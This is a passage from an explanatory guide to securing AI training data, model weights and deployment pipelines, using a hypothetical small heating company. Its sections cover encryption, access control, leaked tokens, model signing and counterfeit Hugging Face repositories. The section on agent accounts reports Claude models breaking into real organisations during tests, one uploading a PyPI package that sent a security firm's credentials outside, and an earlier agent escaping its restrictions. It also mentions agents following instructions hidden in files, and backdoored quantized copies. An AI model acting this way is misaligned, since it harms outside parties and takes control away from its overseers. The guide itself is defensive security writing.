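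If a thief has gained permission to use the master key, the company should withdraw that permission. If the thief has the unencrypted data key, rotating the master key won't help, according to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*. The company has to re-encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key, though this won't protect any copy the thief has already taken.

### What encryption at rest stops

AWS has encrypted every new upload to S3 with AES-256 since January 2023, but it decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, authorised users access encrypted and unencrypted files in the same way. The table compares this default with envelope encryption that the company does itself before uploading the checkpoint to S3.

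| Attack | Provider's default encryption | Company's own envelope encryption |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk from the data centre | Checkpoint unreadable | Checkpoint unreadable |
| An intruder with a stolen storage token copies the bucket but can't use the master key | Checkpoint readable | Checkpoint unreadable |
| Malicious code takes over a program that can request decryption | Checkpoint readable | Checkpoint readable |
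| An intruder deletes the file | Checkpoint lost | Checkpoint lost |

The second row is the main reason to do the extra work, since leaked tokens are common and stolen data-centre disks are rare. The protection works only if the storage token doesn't also give access to the master key. If the company puts both permissions in one token for convenience, an intruder who gets that token can read everything.

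The third row shows the limit of any encryption at rest. The company's chatbot has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the key service can't distinguish the chatbot from malicious code running inside it. Limiting the number of requests would not help much, because a single request returns the data key for all 140 GB. The company can, however, allow very few programs to request the key.

AES-256 encryption adds little expense or computing time. AWS includes it at no extra charge and reports no effect on performance, and most modern processors have built-in instructions for it. The main burden is managing the keys, because a mistake there can lock the company out of its own files.

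NSA also recommends certified storage devices whose cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, comply with FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. It leaves the exact security level to each organisation. A company that rents storage from a large cloud provider can usually get certified modules without buying any equipment. But a certificate applies to a particular version of a module, so a company that uses only certified versions may have to wait before installing a security fix. Certification also doesn't cover whether the company gave the right people access, so a small company should set the right permissions first.

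### A record that exposes later edits

Encryption does not show whether an authorised user has changed a dataset, which is the purpose of the signed, append-only record that NSA recommends. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, which links them in a chain. This example, with invented hashes, shows three months of customer replies:

| Entry | File added | Hash of the file | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
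|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January's replies | a17c | None | 6e02 |
| 2 | February's replies | c58d | 6e02 | 91b7 |
| 3 | March's replies | 08f4 | 91b7 | 2d6a |

A program computes the last column from everything else in the row. Suppose that in April someone puts a wrong telephone number into fifty of February's replies. The file's hash is no longer c58d, so it doesn't match entry 2. If the attacker changes entry 2 to match, the hash of that entry changes from 91b7 to, say, 47fa, but entry 3 still records 91b7. If the attacker changes entry 3 as well, its own hash is no longer 2d6a.

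The three entries now agree again, so the chain alone is not enough to detect the forgery. Signatures make the forgery much harder, because the attacker would need the private key of everyone who signed an entry from February onwards. The engineers should also save the latest hash, 2d6a, somewhere the attacker can't reach. The saved hash would reveal both the forgery and the removal of entry 3, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

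The record can't stop an authorised engineer from adding poisoned replies in April and signing them, but it would show who added the file and when, which would help the company find every model trained since then.

An append-only record seems to conflict with a duty to delete old data, and the NSA accepts that some deletions may be necessary. The simplest solution is to keep only hashes in the record, so that a company can delete a file and leave its entry in place. The company should hash whole files rather than single values such as telephone numbers, because anyone could identify a hashed telephone number by hashing every possible number.

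NSA also recommends checking the database's certificate whenever a training run reads from it. A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted authority about who owns a public key. If the check fails, NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database. A valid certificate shows only that the program has reached the right database, so it should check the chain of hashes too.

The check takes a fraction of a second, but a failure can be expensive. If the company rents eight processors at $3 an hour each, a two-day audit costs 8 × $3 × 48 = $1,152 in idle time, plus the engineers' work. Many failures will be false alarms caused by certificates that people forgot to renew. NSA makes no exception for expired certificates, but if expiry is the only problem and the files and the chain still match the saved hash, it seems reasonable to renew the certificate and continue. The company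 should decide this in advance, because an engineer with a deadline may otherwise switch the check off.

### Backups

The UK NCSC tells organisations to keep critical files in offline backups and to be able to restore a known good state. A backup that is always connected to the network is less useful, because an intruder who can reach the original can often reach the backup too.

Attackers can use a storage provider's own encryption to make files unreadable. ITPro's *Hackers are turning Amazon S3 bucket encryption against customers* describes a group called Codefinger that did this to at least two AWS customers. S3 let users supply their own encryption keys, so the group encrypted the victims' files with keys that only the attackers had. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* notes that such attacks do not rely on a flaw in AWS. In April 2026, AWS switched off customer-supplied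 keys by default for new buckets, but an intruder whose stolen credentials allow changes to a bucket's settings could switch them on or delete the files.

The heating company should back up the raw and cleaned data, the chosen checkpoint, the record of changes and the base model, which its publisher might remove from the hub. It doesn't need to back up caches or search indexes, because it can rebuild them. It should also keep some older backups. If it overwrites its only backup every week and doesn't discover the poisoned replies for a month, the backup will contain them too.

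S3 can lock a backup so that nobody can delete it before a certain date, but deleting the master key still makes the backup unreadable. The permission to delete keys therefore needs as much protection as the backup itself. AWS's quick method for changing master keys also fails on locked files, and under the strictest kind of lock the company has to keep the old key until the lock expires. The only way to be sure a backup works is to restore it occasionally, compare the hashes and load the model.

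### Deleting files by destroying the key

The UK NCSC advises developers to document how long they will keep each dataset and model. When that time is up, ordinary deletion often isn't enough, because it usually removes only the file's directory entry and leaves the contents on the disk until other data overwrites them.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, because the extra passes add very little protection. Overwriting also works poorly on flash storage, which moves data around and has spare areas that ordinary programs can't reach. Cloud customers have no access to the physical disks.

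The alternative, called cryptographic erase, is to destroy the key. Without the data key, the encrypted checkpoint is unreadable, even if copies remain on disks and in backups. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, the method works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key is gone, including backups. The final version (NIST, 2025), released two months later, clarifies when organisations can use this method with keys managed by an outside service.

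The company may fail the first condition. Some of its customer records are six years old, and AWS's *Default encryption FAQ* explains that S3 did not automatically encrypt unencrypted files uploaded before January 2023. Making an encrypted copy now doesn't erase the unencrypted original.

The second condition affects how the company organises its keys. An encrypted data key is stored beside its checkpoint, so each backup of the checkpoint probably includes the key too. To make all these copies unreadable at once, the company has to destroy the master key, which also makes every other file that depends on it unreadable. The engineers should therefore use a separate master key for each group of files they expect to delete together, such as one project or one year of e-mails.

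### Why a trained model keeps deleted records

As with poisoned data, deleting a customer's e-mails doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. During training, each record slightly changes the weights, and later records change them further. A model with a single weight shows why this is hard to undo. The weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each record it reads. If the records are 10, 20 and 6, the weight changes like this:

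0 → 5 → 12.5 → 9.25

If the company deletes the first record from its disk, the weight is still 9.25. If it had never used that record, the result would have been different:

0 → 10 → 8

The first record originally added 5 to the weight, but subtracting 5 now would give 4.25 instead of 8. The later steps started from the changed weight and reduced the record's effect to 1.25. An engineer can work out the right correction in this tiny model. In a model with 70 billion weights, each step depends on all the earlier ones in far more complicated ways, and nobody has a practical way to calculate the correction exactly.

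The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. The heating company can start again from its base model, which was not trained on the customer's e-mails. It also has to delete the old checkpoints and optimizer states, because they contain traces of the record. Google notes that retraining can take weeks or months for larger models, and suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs in the meantime. A filter can stop the chatbot from repeating a customer's address, but anyone who steals the weights may still be able to recover it. Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove a record's influence without full retraining, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of it.

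Records are much easier to delete when the model only looks them up than when it has trained on them. If a customer's repair reports are only in the search index, the engineers can delete the passages and their embeddings, and the chatbot can no longer retrieve them. A company that expects many deletion requests should therefore keep personal details in the index and out of the training data.

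## Controlling who can read and change the files

Encryption doesn't protect a file from anyone who has permission to decrypt it, so the heating company also has to decide who gets that permission. Both engineers and all their programs currently use one storage token that can read, change and delete everything. Sharing the token saves time, but anyone who steals it would have the same access, and a faulty script could delete the wrong folder. The alternative is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access needed for the task.

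### Who and what needs access

The engineers list everyone and everything that uses the files. Most of the entries are programs.

| Person or program | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Export program | Office systems | Raw records (add only) |
| Cleaning program | Raw records | Cleaned data awaiting review |
| Engineers | Cleaned data and test results; raw records on request | Scripts; the signed record of accepted data |
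| Training program | Accepted data and the base model | New checkpoints (add only) |
| Chatbot | The published model and the search index | Its own logs (add only) |
| Publishing program | The approved checkpoint | The published model |
| Backup program | Encrypted files, without the keys | Backups (add only) |

The table lists read and write access separately because they allow different kinds of harm. The chatbot receives text from strangers, so it is the program an attacker is most likely to take over. An attacker who did so could copy the published weights, but could not replace them or edit the data for the next model. The training program can't edit its own data either, so a bug in it can't damage the only cleaned copy.

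"Add only" means that a program can create files but can't overwrite or delete them, so a crash during training can't destroy last week's checkpoint. Surplus checkpoints still have to be removed, and a small clean-up program can do this if it has permission to delete files in the checkpoint folder only.

People and programs need separate accounts. An engineer can sign in with a password and confirm the login on a phone, while a training program has to start at night without anyone present. If a company's chatbot runs under an engineer's account, closing that account when the engineer leaves would stop the chatbot, so the company will probably leave the account open. A program also needs the same few files every time, so its permissions can be much narrower than a person's.

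With only two engineers, some of this separation is weak, because whoever manages permissions can grant themselves more. The company can at least alert the other engineer whenever permissions change. A developer whose weights are worth stealing has to plan more seriously for dishonest insiders.

### A second person's approval

Publishing a model and exporting data in bulk are hard to undo, because the company can't recall files that other people have downloaded. Both should need approval from a second engineer. The engineer who wants to publish submits the file names, sizes and hashes. The second engineer compares the hashes with those of the model they tested. The publishing program then copies only files with the approved hashes, so nobody can swap a file between approval and publication.

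A list of file sizes helps the reviewer notice mistakes. If the request is for a 336 MB adapter but the total is just over 1 GB, the folder probably also includes the optimizer state. A reviewer who approves every request without looking adds no protection, so the company should require approval only for the few actions that need it.

The heating company depends on Ultralytics, which makes the current version of YOLO, the image model the engineers chose. According to Nguyen and colleagues, attackers exploited a flaw to publish malicious Ultralytics packages that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Developers using the package noticed a problem with the published version, and other projects, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, detected the mining. A required approval might have stopped the malicious release, since nobody at Ultralytics had planned it, but only if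 the attackers could not publish without approval.

### Credentials that expire

The tokens in the company's settings file work until someone cancels them. A short-lived token stops working by itself, usually within hours. For the training program, the process would be:

1. The program starts on a rented server, and the cloud provider gives it a signed statement of which server and program it is.
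2. The program sends this statement to a token service, which looks up what the training program may do.
3. The service returns a signed token with those permissions and an expiry time one hour away.
4. At each request, the storage service checks the signature, the expiry time, and whether the permissions cover that file and action.
5. Before the hour ends, the program requests another token.

A two-day training run uses about 48 tokens, and no engineer has to copy or store any of them. However, an intruder who controls the server can request new tokens in the same way. Short-lived tokens mainly help when one leaks outside the server, such as into a log, a notebook or a public repository. If an outside service offers only long-lived tokens, the engineers should give each token the narrowest permissions available and set a date to replace it.

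### What a thief gains from each token

Suppose the company's storage account holds 12 GB of customer records, 8 GB of boiler photos and two checkpoints of 140 GB each, 300 GB in total. The company hasn't yet encrypted these files with its own keys. At 10:00 an engineer publishes a notebook showing how to load the photos but forgets to remove the access token. A thief with a gigabit connection finds the token at 10:30.

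| | Full access to the account, no expiry | One folder, read-only, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | 300 GB | 8 GB of photos |
| Time needed to copy them | 40 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Customer records and weights | Thief can copy all of them | Out of reach |
| Training data and models | Thief can alter or replace them | Thief can't change anything |
| Deletion | Thief can delete everything | Thief can't delete anything |
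| If the thief finds the token at 14:00 instead | Same access as at 10:30 | No access |
| Work for the company afterwards | Treat every customer as affected; check every file against the signed record | Decide whether any of the photos were private |

Limiting which folder a token can open protects better against a fast thief than limiting how long the token works. If the full-access token had also expired after an hour, the thief would still have had 30 minutes, enough to copy 225 GB, including every customer record. The time limit matters more if the thief finds the token late, and many leaked tokens stay public for years.

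### Microsoft's storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers once published a token much like the one in the middle column. They wanted to share image-recognition models through a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the Wiz security researchers who found the problem, explains that the link opened the whole storage account and exposed 38 TB of private files, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

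Anyone with the link could also overwrite or delete the files. The models were in a pickle format, so an attacker could have added hostile code to all of them. People who followed Microsoft's download instructions would then have run that code.

The researchers put the link on GitHub in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051, which was a good opportunity to check what the link opened. Wiz found the link on 22 June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it was first posted.

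Administrators had little chance of noticing the link by looking at the account, which appeared private. Azure let users create this kind of link on their own computers, so it kept no record that the link existed. Cancelling a link meant replacing the account's key, which also disabled every other link made with that key. Microsoft's scanner for leaked secrets had flagged the link but wrongly marked it as a false positive, according to Rewterz, a security company. Microsoft found no evidence that the link had exposed customer data.

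Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account. This is its most useful suggestion because it works even when someone sets the permissions wrongly. With a separate account, the link would have opened only files that Microsoft meant to share, although it would also have needed to be read-only to protect the models from changes. Wiz also suggests links that expire within seven days. That works for a contractor, but a public download page needs a permanent address, so a public, read-only folder is better there.

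### Tokens in public code

Leaks like Microsoft's are very common. The company GitGuardian scans GitHub for secrets, meaning passwords, keys and tokens. In 2025, it detected 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code), 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). But the number of commits rose by 42.7%, so developers leaked about 6% fewer secrets per commit.

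Secrets for AI services are an exception. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of them, up 81%, or about 27% more per commit. The total includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. GitHub can block a commit when it recognises a secret, but keys from newer companies are more likely to get past this check. Many AI services are new, which probably explains part of the rise.

Tokens like the heating company's hub token leak often. GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast* reports more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about the same as in 2024. This count doesn't measure the potential harm, which depends on what each key allows. A thief could do almost nothing with a key that only reads public models, but could use one with write access to the company's repository to replace its published model.

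Many owners never cancel a leaked secret. daily.dev's *GitGuardian Reports an 81% Surge of AI Service Leaks* says that 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026. GitGuardian emails the author when it finds a secret, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025, so not all of these owners can have been unaware of the leak. Some developers may delete the line with the secret and assume the problem is solved. But the secret stays visible in the earlier versions of the code that GitHub keeps, so the owner has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

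Krebs on Security reported in May 2026 that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept credentials for several highly privileged cloud accounts in a public GitHub repository. Keeping code private doesn't fully solve the problem. According to daily.dev, internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets, presumably because developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to read the code. An intruder who reaches a company's private code may therefore find tokens for its other systems.

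The engineers can install a scanner that checks each commit before it leaves their computers. It will miss some secrets, as Microsoft's did, so removing long-lived tokens from the settings file is more reliable.

### Servers left open

A thief doesn't need a token if a server accepts requests from anyone, which often begins with a small change to a setting. A program that listens at 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. If an engineer changes the address to 0.0.0.0, the program accepts connections from every network the computer is connected to.

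If the engineers run a photo-labelling tool on their rented server and one of them makes this change so that a colleague can help, it can let in anyone on the internet, because the server has a public address. On an office computer behind a firewall, the same change would probably let in only other people in the office. Many tools of this kind have no password by default because their developers expected one person to use them on one computer.

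In January 2025, researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open in a browser without a password. They listed about 30 of the company's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, then checked network ports (the numbered entrances to a server) other than the two that websites normally use. Within minutes, they found the database at two of the addresses.

The DeepSeek database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Visitors had full control over it, so they could have altered or deleted its contents. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read other files on the server, but Wiz did not try. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

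The oldest log entries were from 6 January, and Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity* dates Wiz's report to 29 January. If the database went online when its logs began, it was open for about three weeks at most. This is only a guess, because the database may have gone online earlier and deleted older entries.

A password, a private network address or a firewall that blocked unlisted ports would each have kept Wiz out. The heating company should use all three, because an engineer in a hurry may switch one off. Someone should also scan every port on the company's servers once a month from an outside connection, such as a phone's mobile data. Testing only the website would miss an exposed database like DeepSeek's.

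### Business software from other companies

The company also gives outside software, such as its booking and payroll tools, access to its systems. In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had used flaws in such software to enter internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

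Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and business partners, and some basic user account records. The company said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

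Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outside researchers to find flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the minimum. In its draft report, Cathedral describes the weaknesses as a wake-up call for every American company.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. The report also quotes Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's draft for *The Washington Post*.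 He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although he acknowledged that many companies struggle with this.

Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's weights, as one would expect if Anthropic keeps them separate from its business systems. But the test is weak evidence that a thief would not have reached them, because Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed. A thief could also have searched the internal messages for passwords or details of where the weights are stored.

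The heating company can reduce this risk by listing every outside tool connected to its systems and removing those it no longer uses. A booking tool needs customers' names and appointment times, but may have permission to read the whole company drive, including the raw export. Training data and weights should be kept in a separate account that no business software can access. The company can't check whether it uses the software involved in the Anthropic case, because neither side has named the suppliers.

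### What to record and what to look for

Permissions restrict intruders, but engineers also need logs to find out what an intruder did. For each request to open, change or delete a file, the log should record the time, account, file, action, amount of data and network address, and whether the request succeeded. It should also record new tokens, permission changes, requests to decrypt data keys, approvals, and any change to the logging itself.

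Failed requests are especially useful for spotting problems the engineers need to know about. The chatbot never needs the raw customer records, so if its account tries to open them, either someone has taken over the account or an engineer has made a mistake.

Cloud services may not record all of this by default. Wiz explains that Azure customers have to switch on detailed logging for each storage account to see how people use sharing links, and that this logging costs more for busy accounts. Azure's automatic summaries go back only 93 days, less than a tenth of the time that Microsoft's link was public. The heating company should keep its detailed logs for at least a year, because it may discover a leak long after the leak began.

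An alert on the number of e-mails an account opens each day can reveal bulk copying. Suppose the company has 50,000 customer e-mails and an engineer normally opens about 40 a day. An alert at 200 a day would catch anyone who copied them all in an afternoon. A thief who stayed just below that limit would need about 250 days. Other warning signs are an account that lists every folder before opening files, reads from a part of the archive it has never used, or connects from an unfamiliar address.

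The engineers should set an alert for any read of the 140 GB checkpoint by an account other than the chatbot's, and for any read by the chatbot's account when the chatbot hasn't just restarted. A limit on the number of files read wouldn't catch a thief, who only has to read one. A limit on the amount of data low enough to catch the theft would also be triggered every time the chatbot starts, because it reads the whole file.

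Like theft, retraining a model involves reading a lot of data quickly, so it could set off the same alerts. Engineers can avoid this by registering each training run in advance, with its account, folder and expected duration. If they switch off the alerts during training instead, a thief could copy files then without being noticed.

An intruder may try to delete the logs, so they should go to a separate account where the company's programs can add entries but not change them. Few people should be able to read them. DeepSeek's exposed database was a set of logs, and the exposure caused much more harm because they contained chats and working keys. An access log can identify a token by a reference number instead of including the token.

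### AI agents need their own accounts

One of the engineers uses an AI agent to write and test code. If the agent runs under the engineer's account, it can open everything the engineer can, and the log shows the same name for both. If that account copies all the customer e-mails, the log won't show whether the engineer or the agent did it. Approvals become unreliable too, because an agent using the second engineer's account could approve a release that no second person had looked at.

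An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices, because it works quickly and may follow instructions hidden in the files it reads, like those in the malicious chat template described earlier. The engineer should give it a separate account with access to the scripts and, say, 500 masked e-mails for testing. It can suggest code changes, but a person decides whether to accept them. Its token should expire when the task ends, and the agent should have no permission to create tokens, approve requests or publish anything.

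The ban on publishing matters because an agent can harm computers it has no access to. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into real organisations in three incidents during its own tests. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes a case in which a model uploaded a package to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Fifteen systems that the model had no information about then downloaded it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to test them for malware, and the code sent that company's credentials to an outside location.

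The law firm contrasts this with an earlier case, in which an agent escaped its restrictions and reached systems it could log in to. For that kind of failure, the firm recommends knowing what agents can reach, controlling their credentials and monitoring data that leaves the network (egress). These measures would help the heating company, but the PyPI case shows that the company also has to control what an agent can upload for others to use.

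Coding agents can also add to the number of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since developers remain in control. People who use coding agents may also work on projects that need more keys.

Some leaks come from how developers connect agents to other software. According to daily.dev, GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An engineer who pastes a permanent token into such a file may later publish the file with the rest of the project. The heating company's agent should get short-lived tokens from the same service as the training program, so its configuration file doesn't need to contain a token.

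## Moving files and proving they arrived unaltered

Permissions protect files only in storage the company controls, and files often move into or out of that storage. The base model came from a hub, the boiler photos went to a rented training server, and the finished 140 GB checkpoint now has to reach the server that runs the chatbot. Each transfer raises three separate questions, and a tool that resolves one may not resolve the others.

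| Question | Tool | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone read the file on the way? | Transport encryption | The receiving server can read everything |
| Did the file change? | Hash | An attacker may have replaced the hash along with the file |
| Is the sender who they claim to be? | Digital signature | The signer may be careless or dishonest, or a thief may have signed |

Transport encryption protects data while it moves between two computers. The usual method is TLS, which secures connections to web addresses that begin with "https". When the engineer's computer connects to the hub, the hub's server sends a certificate, and the computer checks that a trusted authority issued it for that address. The two computers then agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper can't work out, and encrypt everything with it. TLS also detects changes in transit, because each encrypted piece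 includes a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the piece.

TLS protects a file only while it travels from the hub's server to the computer downloading it. If an intruder has already changed the weights on the hub's disk, TLS won't detect the change. The certificate identifies the hub, not the person who uploaded the model. If an engineer turns off the certificate check to get past an error message, the computer will accept any server, including an attacker's.

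### Signing a whole model folder

A model is a folder of files that work together, so the engineers need to check all of them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works for any model format or size. For the company's language model, the procedure would be:

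1. On the training server, a signing program computes the hash of every file in the folder, including the configuration, tokenizer files and chat template.
2. The program writes the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the engineers publish beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
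5. Before loading the model, the chatbot's server checks the signature with the company's public key. It then computes all the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

Hashing 140 GB at 1 GB per second takes a little over two minutes at each end, compared with almost nineteen minutes for the transfer itself.

The specification lets the signer choose the key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four options: a plain key, a certificate the signer makes, a certificate from a recognised authority, and the Sigstore service. A plain key is enough for the heating company's own transfers, because the same two engineers control both servers and can copy the public key across themselves.

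### One changed configuration file

Suppose an intruder can write to the folder where the model waits for transfer, and changes one line of the configuration file. That can be enough to cause serious harm, as in the Transformers flaw that SiliconANGLE reported in June. With invented hashes, the chatbot's server would find this:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the file received | Result |
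|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be9… | 4be9… | Match |
| Tokenizer | d013… | d013… | Match |
| Chat template | 72fc… | 72fc… | Match |
| Configuration | a85d… | 1c60… | Changed |

The server does not load the model, although all 140 GB of weights are intact. If the intruder also writes the new hash, 1c60, into the manifest, the company's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder signs the new manifest with another key, the check still fails because the server accepts only the company's key. The intruder might instead add a new Python script without changing any listed file, so the server should also reject any file that is not in the manifest.

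None of this helps if the intruder changes the configuration before step 1, because the company will then sign the altered file itself.

Many publishers sign only part of the folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only the weights, since people often edit or add templates and configuration files afterwards. According to the paper, signing the whole folder and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. If the chatbot's server instead verifies the folder on Monday and loads it on Friday, someone could change a file in between.

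### Sigstore and its public log

A signer with a long-lived private key has to keep it secret for years and replace it before it expires, and users have to find the matching public key. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, checked signatures on Maven Central, the main download site for Java packages. In 2023, problems with public keys, mostly expired or missing ones, caused over 99% of the signature failures.

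Sigstore avoids this by linking a signature to an account the signer already has. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the process. The engineer logs in, for example through GitHub, and a service called Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the account to a new public key. The certificate lasts only a few minutes. The signing program signs the manifest, discards the private key, and records the signature in a public log called Rekor.

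Someone who downloads the model a year later can still check it, because the log shows that it was signed during the minutes when the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person checking has to specify the identity and login provider they expect. Publishers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

The engineer no longer has a private key to steal, but anyone who takes over the engineer's GitHub account can sign as the engineer. The log is also public, so anyone can see who signed something and when. A company that wants to keep its releases confidential can run a private copy of Sigstore or sign with its own key.

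### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The security company HiddenLayer reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting the OpenSSF specification. But a signature protects only users who check it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that the company's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify the signature themselves with a separate tool.

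Signing was rare on Hugging Face before the specification appeared. Schorlemmer and colleagues found about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million in 2023, and only 296 of the signatures were valid, or one for every 6,800 commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). These figures are too old to show what share of models are signed in 2026. They also count a weaker kind of signature, which covers one change to a repository instead of the complete folder.

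Comparison with other sites suggests that requiring signatures would raise the signing rate on Hugging Face. Maven Central requires them, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, although more than a quarter of those signatures were invalid. Docker Hub, a site for packaged software, has a built-in signing tool. Every signature there was valid, but only 1% of releases had one. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing at any of the four sites that Schorlemmer and colleagues studied. A comparison of four sites can't prove that requirements cause people to sign, but most publishers on Hugging Face seem unlikely to do so while signing remains optional.

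### What a valid signature does not prove

A signed model can still be unsafe, since even an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned one. The accounts behind the malicious models described earlier could have signed every file with a valid signature. An attacker can also offer an old version of a model that has a known flaw, along with its original, still valid signature.

Maruseac and colleagues expect later versions of the specification to cover details such as the sources of the training data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly aims to make records about models tamper-proof. Such records would help engineers trace a problem, but they would contain only what the signer chose to write.

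Converting a signed model creates another gap. Most people who run models on their own computers use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. At about 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the company's 140 GB model would shrink to roughly 40 GB. A volunteer usually makes the copy, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The volunteer can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had inserted a backdoor could sign it just as easily.

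Checking a quantized copy means repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no weights. None of the other 198 contained enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion. GGUF has no place to record the compiler and its settings, which can change the result, and only 19 of the models' description pages gave the version of the conversion program.

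The zero is due more to poor records than to a technical barrier. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed more than most, but could not reproduce any of the most common 4-bit files from the published details. After they worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, which arrays to store more precisely, seven of eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. A rough comparison is a poor substitute for an exact match because harmless differences between computers could hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 140 million weights in the company's model. The company can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself.

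### Counterfeit models

In the attacks that fool the most people, users download an unaltered file that the attacker published under a name that looks right. In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors.

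The most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. If a user allowed remote code to run, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the program as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the repository. After the hub removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

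Antipov repeats Pluto Security's warning that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer servers were infected. At one point, nine machines, probably in one cluster, started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

A counterfeit can also copy a specific product. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a description almost identical to the original's. The fake was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. Its loading script fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers.

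Comparing hashes would not have exposed either fake, because users would have compared the attacker's files with the attacker's hashes. A high download count does not show that files are genuine, and a signature helps only if the engineer already knows who should have signed. The engineer should therefore follow a link from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub, and should get the expected signing identity from that website too.

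### Abandoned account names

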